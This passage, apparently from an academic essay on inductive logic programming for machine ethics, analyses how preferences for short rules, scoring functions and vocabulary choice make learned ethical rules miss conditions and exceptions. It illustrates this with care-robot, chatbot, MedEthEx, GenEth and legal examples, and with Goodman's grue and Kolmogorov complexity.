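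That is good enough for their purposes, but in the care home the search order would determine whether a physician can read the record of a patient who has not consented. Reordering the mode declarations or installing a new version of the solver might change the robot's policy, though neither has anything to do with what the supervisor meant.

The output doesn't show that there was a tie either. Someone who reads "sharing without consent is forbidden" sees a sensible rule and has no reason to suspect that another one did equally well. FastLAS may drop the other rule before the final search starts, since the reduced set of rules needs to contain only one of the best hypotheses. D'Asaro's access log, from which FastLAS learned that managers get access, was such a tie, because the rule about high clearance was just as short.

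### Short rules and general rules

A hypothesis can become more general by getting shorter or longer, so the shortest one need not be the most general. Removing a condition from a rule makes it shorter and more general. If we remove `outsider` from "both", we get "no_consent", which forbids more. Adding a rule to a hypothesis also makes it more general, but longer. If we add "outsider" to "no_consent", we get "either", which again forbids more. The two shortest hypotheses lie between "both" and "either", the boundaries of the robot's version space.

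Whether a more general rule protects patients depends on which verdict the program is learning. When rules conclude `forbidden`, dropping a condition makes the robot refuse more often. Suppose the designer had asked for rules that conclude `permitted`, and the home's intended rule was this:

```
permitted(X) :- to_staff(X), consent(X).
```

The four cases fit this rule, but they also fit the shorter rule that staff may see any record. A learner that prefers short rules will adopt the second rule, which lacks a safeguard. The designer's choice of which verdict to treat as positive affects whether a learner that leaves out conditions will be too strict or too lax.

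### Trading length against errors

A program that has to fit every verdict will also fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) reports that such a program is usually too large, with extra rules that only cover wrongly labelled examples. Law and colleagues advise against making a hypothesis much more complex to cover a few more examples, since those examples may be mislabelled.

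The usual remedy is the minimum description length (MDL) principle. It selects the hypothesis for which the length of the hypothesis, plus the length of the data once we know the hypothesis, is smallest. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive an ideal form of it from Bayes's rule. The most probable hypothesis H, given data D, is the one that minimises

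```
−log P(D | H) − log P(H)
```

With logarithms to base 2, each term is a number of bits, because an efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an item of probability p. We rarely know the prior probability P(H), so MDL uses the length of the hypothesis in place of −log₂ P(H), which in effect treats shorter hypotheses as more probable from the start.

The ILP system MaxSynth uses a simple version of this:

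```
score(H) = literals in H + false positives + false negatives
```

A false positive is a permitted act that H forbids, and a false negative is a forbidden act that H permits. The learner picks the hypothesis with the lowest score, and each wrong verdict adds as much to the score as a literal. With very few cases, an empty hypothesis, which forbids nothing, can therefore tie with a rule that gets every case right. On the robot's four cases, "no_consent" scores 2 + 0 = 2 and the empty hypothesis scores 0 + 2 = 2. Vitányi and Li break ties by taking the less complex hypothesis, which here would leave the robot with no rule.

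With more cases, a rule can save more errors than it costs in literals. Suppose the supervisor judges twelve more requests, from staff and outsiders alike, so that "outsider" no longer fits. Six lack consent and she forbids them. Six have consent and she permits five. The last came from a care assistant who had pressed the patient into signing, so she forbids that one too. The robot can record such pressure with a predicate `pressured`, but to cover the case it needs a second rule, `forbidden(X) :- pressured(X)`, with two more literals. Over all sixteen cases the scores are:

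| Hypothesis | Literals | Wrong verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbid nothing | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| forbid everything | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| "no_consent" | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "no_consent" and the rule about pressure | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The hypothesis containing only "no_consent" wins. The program accepts the care assistant's case as one error, so the robot will hand over the record the next time somebody bullies a patient into signing. A second case of this kind would tie the two hypotheses at 4, and a third would make the longer one win.

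If the supervisor had pressed the wrong button, the program would be right to ignore her verdict. But it cannot distinguish a slip from a rare but serious exception, because both appear as one verdict that goes against the pattern. *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* (2025) describes the error part of an MDL score as the description length of the exceptions to the hypothesis, and in ethics the supervisor may care most about those exceptions.

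The score in *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) avoids this trade by minimising the number of misclassified examples first and using the number of literals only to break ties. A learner with this score would keep the rule about pressure, but it would also add as many literals as it needed to fit a mistaken verdict, which is the problem MDL was meant to solve.

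### A penalty for forbidding too much

MaxSynth's score favours trivial rules when the records are one-sided. Suppose the home records only incidents that led to complaints, so every judged case is forbidden. "Forbid everything" then has one literal and no errors, and a rule that forbids only some acts cannot score better. If the home logged only permitted acts, the score would similarly favour the empty hypothesis.

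Sharma and colleagues designed a score to deal with this. It follows the minimum message length (MML) principle, a close relative of MDL with explicit prior probabilities. The score is the length of a message that conveys the hypothesis and then the examples.

Their worked example concerns the numbers 0 to 9. The program is told that 2 and 5 belong to a concept and that 3 does not, and the hypothesis is that the concept is "prime". Stating the hypothesis takes 12.1 bits. Two of those name the predicate, since 4 of the 16 background facts are about primes. Another 6.5 state how reliable the rule's predictions are, and 3.6 state how many of the examples it covers. Identifying the examples takes 2 more bits, because all three are primes and there are four ways to pick three of the four primes below ten. Their labels take 3.4 bits, some of which are needed because the rule is wrong about 3. The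 total is 17.5 bits.

The penalty for over-general rules comes from the step that identifies the examples. If the rule covered all ten numbers, there would be 120 ways to pick three of them, and identifying the right three would take 6.9 bits instead of 2. The further a rule extends beyond the cases seen, the more bits this step takes. Sharma and colleagues counteract this penalty by giving common predicates short codes, so that the program does not draw very narrow conclusions from little data.

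They generated 10,000 random programs for each task, selected the best by each of the two scores, and tested both on new examples. The tasks included puzzles about trains and the guessing game Zendo, and none was about ethics. The scores did not differ significantly on 30 standard tasks, nor did they when the labels contained random noise. MML did better when examples were few. It was ahead at all eight training sizes from 1 to 500, with the largest gain, 6.8 percentage points, from a single example. It also did better in 11 of 12 tests that varied the proportion of positive examples. Giving common predicates shorter codes made a significant difference only with a single example.

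In a further test, a learner that searched with an approximate MML score beat one that used the MDL score by 9.2 points when all the examples were positive and by 25.9 when all were negative. These results are encouraging for a care home, whose records are likely to be scarce and lopsided. Unlike MaxSynth, however, the MML learners are not yet guaranteed to find the best program by their own score.

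### Letting the designer set the score

In FastLAS, the designer writes the scoring function as a small logic program that gives each candidate rule a penalty. The usual program has two lines, one adding a point for the head of a rule and the other adding a point for each condition, so the best hypothesis is the shortest. Without such lines, every rule has a penalty of zero and all the consistent hypotheses tie. FastLAS still returns one of them, but D'Asaro warns users not to rely on which one it returns. The preference for short rules therefore comes from the designer, who can choose a different one.

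Some designers have had good reasons to favor something other than the shortest rule. Cropper and Dumančić describe Metaopt, which looks for programs that run fast. To find a repeated item in a list, it learned a program that sorts the list first. This program is longer than the one Metagol learned, but its running time on a list of n items grows with n log n rather than n². The developers of FastLAS have used custom scores to learn access control policies, a problem close to the robot's.

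The designer can also set penalties for individual cases, because FastLAS adds the penalties for unexplained cases to the score of the rules. D'Asaro demonstrates this with two contradictory examples, one compulsory and one with a penalty of 1. FastLAS returned a rule with a single literal and a score of 2, one point for the rule and one for the example it left unexplained. In the care home, a penalty of 5 on the care assistant's case would raise the score of "no_consent" from 3 to 7. FastLAS would then choose the hypothesis with the rule about pressure, which would stay at 4, but this works only if someone already knows that the case matters.

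The weights given to conditions can also settle the tie between "no_consent" and "outsider". If a condition about the recipient adds three points to a rule's score and a condition about consent adds one, "no_consent" scores 2 and "outsider" scores 4. One home could defend those weights, and another could defend the reverse. The second home's robot would then learn "outsider" from the same four verdicts and give the physician the record.

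## What the shortest rule leaves out in published ethical learners

Whatever weights a designer chooses, an extra condition normally adds to a rule's score, so a program that minimises the score will keep a condition only if some judged case would come out wrong without it. We can therefore work out from the judged cases which parts of an intended rule the program will miss. Several papers on ethical learners print their training cases, so we can check their rules by hand.

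### Every condition needs a contrary case

Let H be a consistent hypothesis with the fewest literals, made up of rules that conclude `forbidden`. Assume that the background knowledge determines whether each condition holds, so that no rule in H depends on what H itself concludes. Let H′ be the result of deleting any one condition from any one rule in H.

1. H′ has one literal fewer than H. No consistent hypothesis is shorter than H, so H′ gives the wrong verdict on at least one judged case.
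2. A rule with a condition removed applies to everything it applied to before, and perhaps more. H′ therefore still forbids every case that the supervisor forbade.
3. The wrong verdict must then be on a case that she permitted. H permits this case and H′ forbids it, so it meets all the other conditions of the rule and fails the deleted one.

We call such a case a contrary case for the condition, and every condition in H has one. Deleting any rule from H must also leave some forbidden case uncovered, so each rule covers at least one forbidden case that no other rule covers.

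A contrary case fails exactly one condition of its rule, so each condition needs its own contrary case. A rule with five conditions therefore needs at least five permitted cases, each failing a different condition. The records robot has only two permitted cases, c2 and c4, each with consent and a staff recipient. Neither fails exactly one condition of the rule "both", so that rule cannot be the shortest.

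The proof assumes that the program finds a shortest hypothesis, that the hypothesis must fit every verdict, that the program's vocabulary allows the shortened rule, and that the rules are not recursive. Suppose H includes the recursive rule that helping with a forbidden act is forbidden. Deleting a condition from another rule might then forbid some unjudged act and, through the rule about helping, an act of helping that the supervisor permitted. A judged case still comes out wrong, but it need not be a near miss of the rule that lost its condition. If H contains its own definition of an exception, deleting a condition from that definition widens the exception, so the case that comes out wrong may be one the supervisor forbade.

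### An exception nobody has shown

Add a fourth feature, `emergency`, to the records example, and suppose that none of the four requests came in an emergency. The home's intended rule is this:

```
forbidden(X) :- no_consent(X), not emergency(X).
```

The rule with the extra condition fits all four cases, but so does "no_consent", which is one literal shorter. A learner that prefers the shortest rule would keep the extra condition only if the examples included a permitted request made in an emergency without consent. An emergency in which the patient had consented would not help, because "no_consent" already permits it.

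A resident collapses, and a paramedic asks the robot for her list of medicines. The resident is unconscious and has no consent on file, and the paramedic is not on the care team. The rules "no_consent", "outsider", "both" and "either" all forbid the robot to hand over the list. They give different results for many requests, but they all lack the same exception, so their agreement here is no reason to trust them.

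If the supervisor afterwards rules that the robot should have shared the list, none of the four rules fits any longer. Two rules with three literals now tie for shortest. One forbids sharing without consent and the other forbids sharing with outsiders, each with an exception for emergencies. The program learns an exception from a case only if no shorter rule accounts for the same verdict. If the first emergency had instead involved a staff physician, her request would have been permitted without consent and in an emergency, as the proof requires. But the two-literal rule against sharing with outsiders would also have permitted it, so the program would have dropped the consent rule and learned nothing about emergencies.

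### Which way the errors go

When the learned rule is the intended rule with conditions missing, we can predict the direction of its mistakes. A missing condition makes a `forbidden` rule too strict and a `permitted` rule too lax, and a missing rule does the opposite:

| The program learns what is | If a condition is missing | If a whole rule is missing |
|---|---|---|
| forbidden | it forbids some acceptable acts | it permits some wrongs |
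| permitted | it permits some wrongs | it forbids some acceptable acts |

The records robot learns what is forbidden and permits everything else, so it can be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. It refuses the paramedic, but it permits reading a record aloud in the dining room or deleting an inconvenient entry, because no judged case involved either. A designer who worries more about unfamiliar wrongs than about needless refusals could have the robot learn what is permitted instead, but then every condition missing from its rules would remove a safeguard.

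The prediction fails if the learned rule uses a different feature from the intended rule. If the home meant "no_consent" and the robot learned "outsider", the robot would refuse a daughter who has her mother's consent and show a physician a record without consent. Being an outsider would then be an accidental correlate, a feature that goes with the verdict in the judged cases but is not the reason for it.

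### The care robot

In the care robot's insulin task, the only informative condition in the vocabulary is whether Hal has a record that the resident is not diabetic. The robot can therefore distinguish only two situations. Its six judged cases include both, though one case of each would have been enough. With N = 2 and m = 2, the formula 2^(N − m) gives a single rule within this vocabulary, so a preference for short rules made no difference to which rule the robot learned.

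The rule leaves out everything else about the act. If a resident without diabetes keeps insulin in her room for her visiting husband, the rule permits Hal to take it for Carla over the resident's objections, even if Carla doesn't need it and no one replaces it.

Dyoub and colleagues adapted their task from a story centered on permission and compensation. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Hal is a diabetic man who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. Carla, also diabetic, has some at home, but Hal has no permission to enter. Coleman, who wrote about the story, thought that Hal could take the insulin but should compensate Carla. Christie, another writer, replied that nobody should die because of poverty, so Hal has no duty to pay even if he can.

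Atkinson and Bench-Capon work through four versions, which differ in whether Hal and Carla have money. They treat both lives as equally important and rank life above freedom, which in their model a person loses by running out of money. On this ranking Hal should take the insulin unless neither of them has money, because then Carla could not replace it and would die. He has to compensate her only when he has money and she does not. Carla is diabetic in all four versions, so the care robot's rule, applied to Hal, would forbid him from taking the insulin in all of them.

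The verdicts differ because of money and urgency, and the robot's rule can't include either. The two cases are not quite equivalent, since nobody in the robot's care home is about to die, and a robot taking one resident's insulin for another should probably be more cautious than a desperate man.

*Value Based Argumentation Frameworks* describes a version in which Carla is a pharmacist, not a diabetic. Taking her insulin no longer endangers her life, which is the danger the robot's rule accounts for. The insulin is still her property, so the argument that Hal should compensate her remains, but the robot would take it without any duty to compensate her.

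Designers who write moral considerations by hand can include theft directly. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses the same story to test a planning program, with one moral theory that forbids stealing absolutely and another that allows it with compensation. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step, and Carla has a 10% chance. The program chose to steal when the two lives ranked equally, but required Hal to stay at home when Carla's life had absolute priority.

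The care robot's second task, about leaving one's room during the pandemic, shows how contrary cases keep conditions in a learned rule. The two conditions that matter in this rule are that the resident is positive for the virus and that the resident goes out. Four of the six judged cases are permitted. In three of them, a resident who is not on record as positive goes out, and any one of these is enough to keep the first condition. In the fourth, a positive resident stays in. Only this case supports the second condition, and without it the program could have returned a shorter rule.

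None of the six cases involves a fire or a trip to hospital, so the rule has no exception for either. If an infected resident's room caught fire, the rule would still classify leaving the room as unethical.

### A chatbot and a sales slogan

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, trained a customer service chatbot with ILED, a learner that takes cases one at a time and revises its rules as it goes. The first case, labelled unethical, was an answer that called a product a healthy way to lose weight without evidence. From this one case, ILED learned the rule that every answer is unethical. The second case, an acceptable answer with evidence behind it, contradicted that rule, so ILED added the condition that evidence is missing.

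The remaining four cases concern emotional manipulation and false beliefs:

| Case | Exploits emotions | Spreads a false belief | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | unethical |
| 4 | yes | no | not unethical |
| 5 | no | no | not unethical |
| 6 | yes | yes | unethical |

Case 3 is the slogan "Without our product you become fat". The table has no answer that spreads a false belief without exploiting emotions, so two rules fit it. One forbids spreading a false belief, and the other forbids it only when the answer also exploits emotions. The trainers wanted to teach that spreading a false belief is wrong in itself, so the shorter rule is the right one.

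ILED had the shorter rule after case 4, but the hypothesis printed after case 6 is the longer one. Case 6 did not require the change, because the shorter rule already classifies it correctly, and Dyoub and colleagues describe the system as revising its rules when a new case is not covered. They do not explain the extra condition, which stops the rule from covering a false belief spread in a calm tone. The chatbot's background knowledge does include a rule against incorrect answers, which would cover some of these cases.

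The code the trainers had in mind also condemns stirring up fear or anger to manipulate customers. Neither rule forbids that on its own, and case 4 prevents the program from learning a simple ban. Perhaps the answer in case 4 was a harmless appeal to emotion. The vocabulary has only one predicate for exploiting emotions and no way to distinguish a warm advertisement from a frightening one, so the chatbot permits both unless something else is wrong with them.

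Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, describe a similar task where choosing the shortest rule would do harm. A salesperson advertises a product as environmentally friendly when this has nothing to do with the customer's question. They object to slogans that are both sensitive and irrelevant. In the training data, all three unethical answers are sensitive and irrelevant and the two acceptable answers are neither, so either condition alone fits all five cases.

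The printed rule forbids an answer only if it is both a sensitive slogan and irrelevant to the question. This matches what the trainers meant, but it is longer than the cases require, even though the learner, XHAIL, is supposed to delete as many literals as it can. A shortest rule would forbid either every sensitive slogan or every irrelevant answer. The first would stop a salesperson from telling a customer who asks about pollution that a detergent is environmentally friendly, and the second would make a remark about the weather unethical. To support the intended rule, the data would need an acceptable answer that is sensitive but relevant and another that is irrelevant but not sensitive.

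In both 2019 papers, the printed rule is longer than the shortest one that fits. The proof shows what an exact minimiser must return, but a printed rule may differ because of the search method or an error in preparing the paper.

The slogan paper also prints two rules learned from other cases that it omits for lack of space. One makes it unethical to give a client information about another client without authorisation. The company's code allows only people responsible for resolving a customer's concern to receive the information. The learned rule applies only when the recipient is a client, so it doesn't stop an employee from telling a journalist. The other rule forbids giving negative information about a competitor, even if it is true. It makes no exception for answering a customer who asks whether the competitor has recalled a dangerous product.

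### How four cases settled eighteen

MedEthEx, the medical adviser that Anderson and colleagues built to learn when one duty yields to another, seems to have needed remarkably little data. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three things describe each case: how much harm the refusal risks (none, some or severe), how much benefit the patient would forgo (none, some or great), and whether the decision is fully autonomous. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, and the program trained on four of them:

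- Case 1: a patient refuses, on long-standing religious grounds, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Accept.
- Case 2: a patient believes a false rumour and refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms. Accept.
- Case 3: a cancer patient who has convinced himself that he is healthy refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. Try again.
- Case 4: a depressed patient refuses simple surgery that could transform his life. Try again.

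If the verdict on each of the other fourteen cases were free, there would be 2^14 = 16,384 ways to complete the set. The learned principle gives a verdict on all of them. It accepts every fully autonomous decision, and it treats the rest like this:

| If the decision is not fully autonomous | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | accept | accept (case 2) | try again (case 4) |
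| Some harm | try again | try again (case 3) | try again |
| Severe harm | try again | try again | try again |

Most of the narrowing comes from the form of the rules. MedEthEx scores how much better one action does than the other on each duty, and each clause of its principle sets a minimum for these differences. An action that is preferred with certain scores must therefore also be preferred with better ones. The records robot had no such assumption about sensitive records.

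This assumption settles twelve of the fourteen undecided cases. In case 1 the worker accepts a fully autonomous decision despite severe harm and a great loss of benefit, so she must also accept the eight fully autonomous decisions where less is at stake. Case 2 settles the less severe case where the patient risks no harm and loses no benefit. Cases 3 and 4 settle the three where at least as much is at stake as in case 3. In the remaining two, the decision is not fully autonomous and the patient risks some or severe harm but loses no benefit. If some harm is enough reason to try again, severe harm must be too, so only three of the 16,384 ways to complete the set remain.

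The program chooses among the three by preferring fewer conditions. The clause for case 3 requires some harm but sets no condition on benefit, because in no judged case is a worker right to accept a refusal that risks harm and forgoes no benefit. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of dividing up the cases would fit, and describe their program as biased towards constraining as few duties as possible.

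This choice affects their conclusion. They say the principle supports the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. In the table, some harm by itself is a reason to try again, but some lost benefit by itself is not. However, the case of some harm by itself is one of the two that the four training cases leave open. A rule that weighs harm and benefit equally would also fit the training cases. It would count one point for some harm or some lost benefit and two for severe harm or a great loss of benefit, and require trying again at two points or more. A third rule, which gives benefit more weight than harm, would fit as well.

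Anderson and colleagues count all fourteen remaining cases as correctly covered, so the project's ethicist presumably agreed with the principle on the two open cases. If so, the support for Ross comes from the ethicist's view of those two, because the program had no evidence about them.

The principle also has limits that no verdict on the eighteen cases could reveal. It measures harm only to the patient, so a worker following it would accept a fully autonomous refusal of antibiotics even if the infection could spread to the whole ward. It does not account for the worker's earlier attempts either, so a patient who has refused five times would get the same treatment as one who has refused once.

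### GenEth and what agreement can show

GenEth, the later system by Anderson and Anderson, searches for a principle "no more specific than needed" to fit its cases. It starts with a principle under which every action is preferable to every other, then narrows that principle until it gives no wrong answer on the judged cases. The search favors generality rather than the fewest literals, but it also leaves out conditions that no case requires.

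One of its tasks asks whether a car should take control from its driver. From six judged cases GenEth learned this principle, in which each number is the amount by which the first action does better than the second on a duty:

```
    staying in lane >= 1
or  preventing collision >= 1
or  preventing harm >= 1
or  keeping to speed limit >= 1  and  preventing harm >= -1
or  staying in lane >= -1  and  driver autonomy >= -1
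    and  keeping to speed limit >= -1  and  preventing harm >= -1
```

The first action is preferable if any line of the principle holds. Each of the first three lines mentions only one of the five duties. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves into an empty lane. If the car took control, it would stay in its lane and hit the child. Taking control is better for staying in lane, so the first line makes it preferable. Leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, so the third line makes that preferable. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, so the principle fails to rank them.

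Staying in lane never conflicted with a person's safety in the judged cases, so the first line has no condition about harm. Anderson and Anderson recognise that a principle drawn from so few cases does not cover every situation or interaction between duties, and they expect further cases to refine it.

The fourth line has an exception for harm because of one training case, in which a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital and the right action is to leave the driver in control. Without that exception, the line would have the car intervene. A shorter line would also fit the training set. The driver in the hospital case is one level over the limit, and the only other speeding driver is two levels over with no excuse, so the single condition "Keeping to speed limit >= 3" separates them. That condition would take control from anyone speeding as much as the second driver, including someone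 with a dying passenger.

To test the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. The project's own ethicist, one of the five, agreed on all 28, and the other four agreed on 95 of 112 (85%).

Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases. GenEth fits its training cases by construction, so agreement on them shows that other ethicists share the trainer's verdicts but does not test the system's generalisations. The four outside ethicists gave 44 answers to the eleven new questions. There were 17 disagreements in total, so between 27 and 44 of those answers (61% to 100%) matched GenEth's, depending on how many of the disagreements were on new questions.

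Agreement on a new question favours a rule only over rivals that would answer differently. One of the two new driving questions, about a driver mildly over the speed limit with no hospital in view, separates the rival rules quite well. If that speed counts as one level over, the car should take control under the printed fourth line but not under the shorter one, so the majority's agreement supports the printed version. The other new question is about a driver who brakes for a bale of hay. Neither question tests whether a car should hold its lane at the cost of a life.

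Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would raise the score. It probably would, but it might also hide what the system's features leave out. An ethicist who disagrees with the system may have thought of something missing from those features, and is less likely to think of it when the question directs attention to them.

Agreement on the verdicts also doesn't settle which moral theory explains them. The Andersons build on Ross's account of prima facie duties, which are duties that hold unless a stronger one overrides them, and they value it partly because it allows for needed exceptions. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, object that this takes for granted which exceptions are needed. They defend a form of utilitarianism that judges acts by the happiness they produce and requires a good enough result,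 not the best possible one. They argue that this theory gives the same verdict as the duties do in the Andersons' example of a robot that must know when to override an elderly patient's wishes. The ethicists could therefore agree with every answer the robot gives in that case without favouring Ross's theory.

### Rules from court judgments

The Italian legal tool shows the same omissions in a field where the exceptions are already written down. From a past judgment, Dovier and colleagues had ILASP learn this rule:

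```
damage(R, V) :- R != V, agent(R), agent(V), slap(R, V).
```

Under the learned rule, R has caused damage to V if R slapped V and they are different people. The rule has no condition about intent, self-defence or what the slap did to the victim, so a person who slaps a friend to wake him from a faint has caused damage. The mode declarations printed with the example list `slap` as the only condition for the rule's body, so ILASP could not have added another.

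By contrast, a rule for personal injury that Dovier and colleagues wrote by hand requires that the offender caused an illness and intended harm. The two rules have different conclusions, and a court could still consider intent after finding damage, so the learned rule need not lead to a wrong conviction. But anyone who reads `damage` as a finding of guilt will miss the requirement of intent.

One way Dovier and colleagues add safeguards by hand is to run their encoding of the criminal code against known cases. If a case makes the program inconsistent, they loosen the rule responsible by adding a condition such as `not exception(...)`. This still depends on a known case having raised the exception.

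The other way is to list complete candidate rules in advance. ILASP then has to accept or reject each rule as a whole, so it cannot delete a condition just because no judgment supports it, and the proof no longer applies. For example, a lawyer could list a rule about slaps that excludes self-defence and leave out the version without that exclusion.

ILASP also learns much faster from a list of rules. For beatings and personal injury, with about 22 judgments, it took 0.24 seconds with a list of 21 rules and more than nine minutes with mode declarations that generated 93,996 candidates. But somebody has to think of each exception before the program starts, because ILASP can no longer find a rule that the lawyers did not list.

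## How the chosen vocabulary decides which rule is shortest

A lawyer who writes out candidate rules in advance limits what the program can learn. A designer who only chooses the predicates also influences what it learns, but less visibly, by determining how long each rule is.

A small change to the records example is enough to show this. Until now, a single feature, `no_consent`, has recorded that the patient did not agree. Suppose the designer replaces it with two plainer facts, whether the patient signed a form and whether she agreed aloud. The supervisor accepts either as consent. The patient in c2 had signed a form but said nothing, and the patient in c4 had agreed aloud but signed nothing:

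| Case | signed | spoken | outsider | sensitive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 (relative) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | forbidden |
| c2 (physician) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | permitted |
| c3 (neighbour) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | forbidden |
| c4 (nurse) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | permitted |

The people, the requests and the verdicts are the same as before. If the designer allows the conditions `outsider`, `sensitive`, `not signed` and `not spoken`, the rule against sharing without consent becomes:

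```
forbidden(X) :- not signed(X), not spoken(X).
```

This rule has three literals and needs both conditions, since `not signed` alone would forbid c4 and `not spoken` alone would forbid c2. "Outsider" still has two literals, and no other rule that short fits the cases. In the old vocabulary the two rules tied, and which one was returned depended on the search order. Now every program that minimises literals exactly will return "outsider", and the robot will give the physician the record of a patient who has not consented.

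The consent rule is not the shortest, even though each of its conditions has a contrary case, c2 for `not signed` and c4 for `not spoken`. Every condition of a shortest rule must have a contrary case, but a longer rule can meet that requirement too.

The designer could just as easily have split up the care team. If physicians and nurses are its only members, `not physician` and `not nurse` can together replace `outsider`. That gives four vocabularies for the same four cases:

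| Predicates for consent | Predicates for the team | Literals in the consent rule | Literals in the team rule | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | 2 | 2 | the two rules tie |
| signed, spoken | one | 3 | 2 | the team rule |
| one | physician, nurse | 2 | 3 | the consent rule |
| signed, spoken | physician, nurse | 3 | 3 | four rules tie |

The last vocabulary adds two rules that nobody would have proposed. One requires a signature for sharing unless the recipient is a nurse, and the other requires spoken consent unless the recipient is a physician.

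The home has the same obligation to its patients whichever vocabulary the designer picks. Only a written rule has a length, and that length depends on the language it is written in.

A verdict on a well-chosen case can still override the effect of the vocabulary. Suppose the supervisor forbids a physician's request when the patient has neither signed nor spoken. The "outsider" rule then no longer fits the verdicts, and the rule with `not signed` and `not spoken` becomes the single shortest rule that does.

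The designer can also make the consent rule short again by adding one line to the background knowledge and allowing `no_consent` as a condition:

```
no_consent(X) :- not signed(X), not spoken(X).
```

This restores the tie, because the learner counts the literals in its hypothesis but not those in the background knowledge. "Outsider" was short for the same reason, since somebody had already decided who belongs to the care team and encoded that decision in a predicate.

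### Green, grue and the law of gravity

Goodman's emeralds show the same reversal with perfect symmetry. Let `before_t(X)` mean that somebody examines X before time t. In a language with `green` and `blue` as basic predicates, "all emeralds are green" takes two literals and "all emeralds are grue" takes six:

```
"all green"    green(X) :- emerald(X).

"all grue"     green(X) :- emerald(X), before_t(X).
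               blue(X)  :- emerald(X), not before_t(X).
```

It is tempting to say that grue is the more complicated property because its definition mentions a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why this does not work. Goodman paired grue with "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if somebody examines them before t and green otherwise. Someone who starts with `grue` and `bleen` as basic predicates needs the time to define green:

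```
"all grue"     grue(X)  :- emerald(X).

"all green"    grue(X)  :- emerald(X), before_t(X).
               bleen(X) :- emerald(X), not before_t(X).
```

The literal counts have changed places, though both hypotheses make the same claims about emeralds as before.

Scientific laws have the same problem. Pruss (2014), in *Simplicity, language-independence and laws*, compares Newton's law of gravity, in which the force falls with the square of the distance, with a rival whose exponent is 2 plus a tiny fraction. The rival looks longer, but introducing the letter H for its exponent removes the difference. Maxwell (2000), in *Simplicity*, treats this as one of two basic problems about simplicity in science, since a change of terminology can make any simple theory complex and any complex theory simple.

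When rules are written as programs, the choice of programming language can change which rule is shortest. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a learner that has seen ten zeros and gives more weight to continuations with shorter programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with different basic operations, the second program could be shorter, and the learner would then expect a one next.

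### A constant that can outweigh the cases

Algorithmic information theory has a well-known reply. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x in a language U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in U that prints x. A language is universal if it can express every computation that any computer can carry out. The invariance theorem says that for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

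```
|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c
```

The constant depends on U and V but not on x. To prove this, take the shortest program for x in V and put an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of it. This is a program in U that prints x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for U written in V gives the same kind of bound in the other direction. In the example from *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), one constant bounds the difference between the lengths of the shortest LISP and Python programs for every string, and it is negligible once the strings are long enough.

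*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's guess about the size of the constant. He expected estimates made in different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, a definite number. A few hundred bits is negligible for a novel, but it is far more than the four bits in the supervisor's four verdicts, each of which is a choice between forbidden and permitted.

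The corresponding guarantee about prediction is just as weak when cases are few. Suppose a predictor loses −log₂ p bits when an event to which it gave probability p occurs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves that a predictor that averages over many others loses at most a fixed number of bits more than any one of them. Changing the universal language therefore adds at most a constant to the total loss. If that constant is 200 bits, a robot that gives every verdict a probability of one half, and so loses one bit per case, would stay within 200 bits of a perfect predictor for the first 200 cases. A guarantee of this size therefore doesn't ensure that a robot will predict the fifth verdict better than chance.

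It also matters whether the languages or the sequence are chosen first. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two languages and then look at longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol approaches zero, but if we fix the sequence and then choose the languages, the difference "can be literally anything". A designer who builds a vocabulary for a known, small task is in the second situation. *LT^2C^2* (2013) gives the extreme case, which is that any given sequence has the least possible complexity on some machine.

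Muhlstein proves a similar result about hypotheses. For any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, we can find a universal language that ranks those hypotheses by length in any order we like. We can't decide which ranking to use by choosing the simplest language, because each language is simplest when we measure in that language, since every other one then needs an interpreter.

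Vitányi and Li take the opposite view and call the shortest description length "asymptotically unique and objective". They are right about the limit, but the care home rules are far too simple for it to apply. Pruss makes this objection about physics, where the fundamental laws may be too short for a theorem about very complex cases to help, and rules with two or three literals are even shorter.

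A more practical reply is to put prior knowledge before the new data, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests. In the extreme case, this would be all of science. The whole sequence would then be so long that the choice of language would hardly affect the next prediction. For the robot, the prior knowledge might include professional codes, court decisions and thousands of complaints about confidentiality. That would probably help a good deal, but a typical ILP task contains nothing like it.

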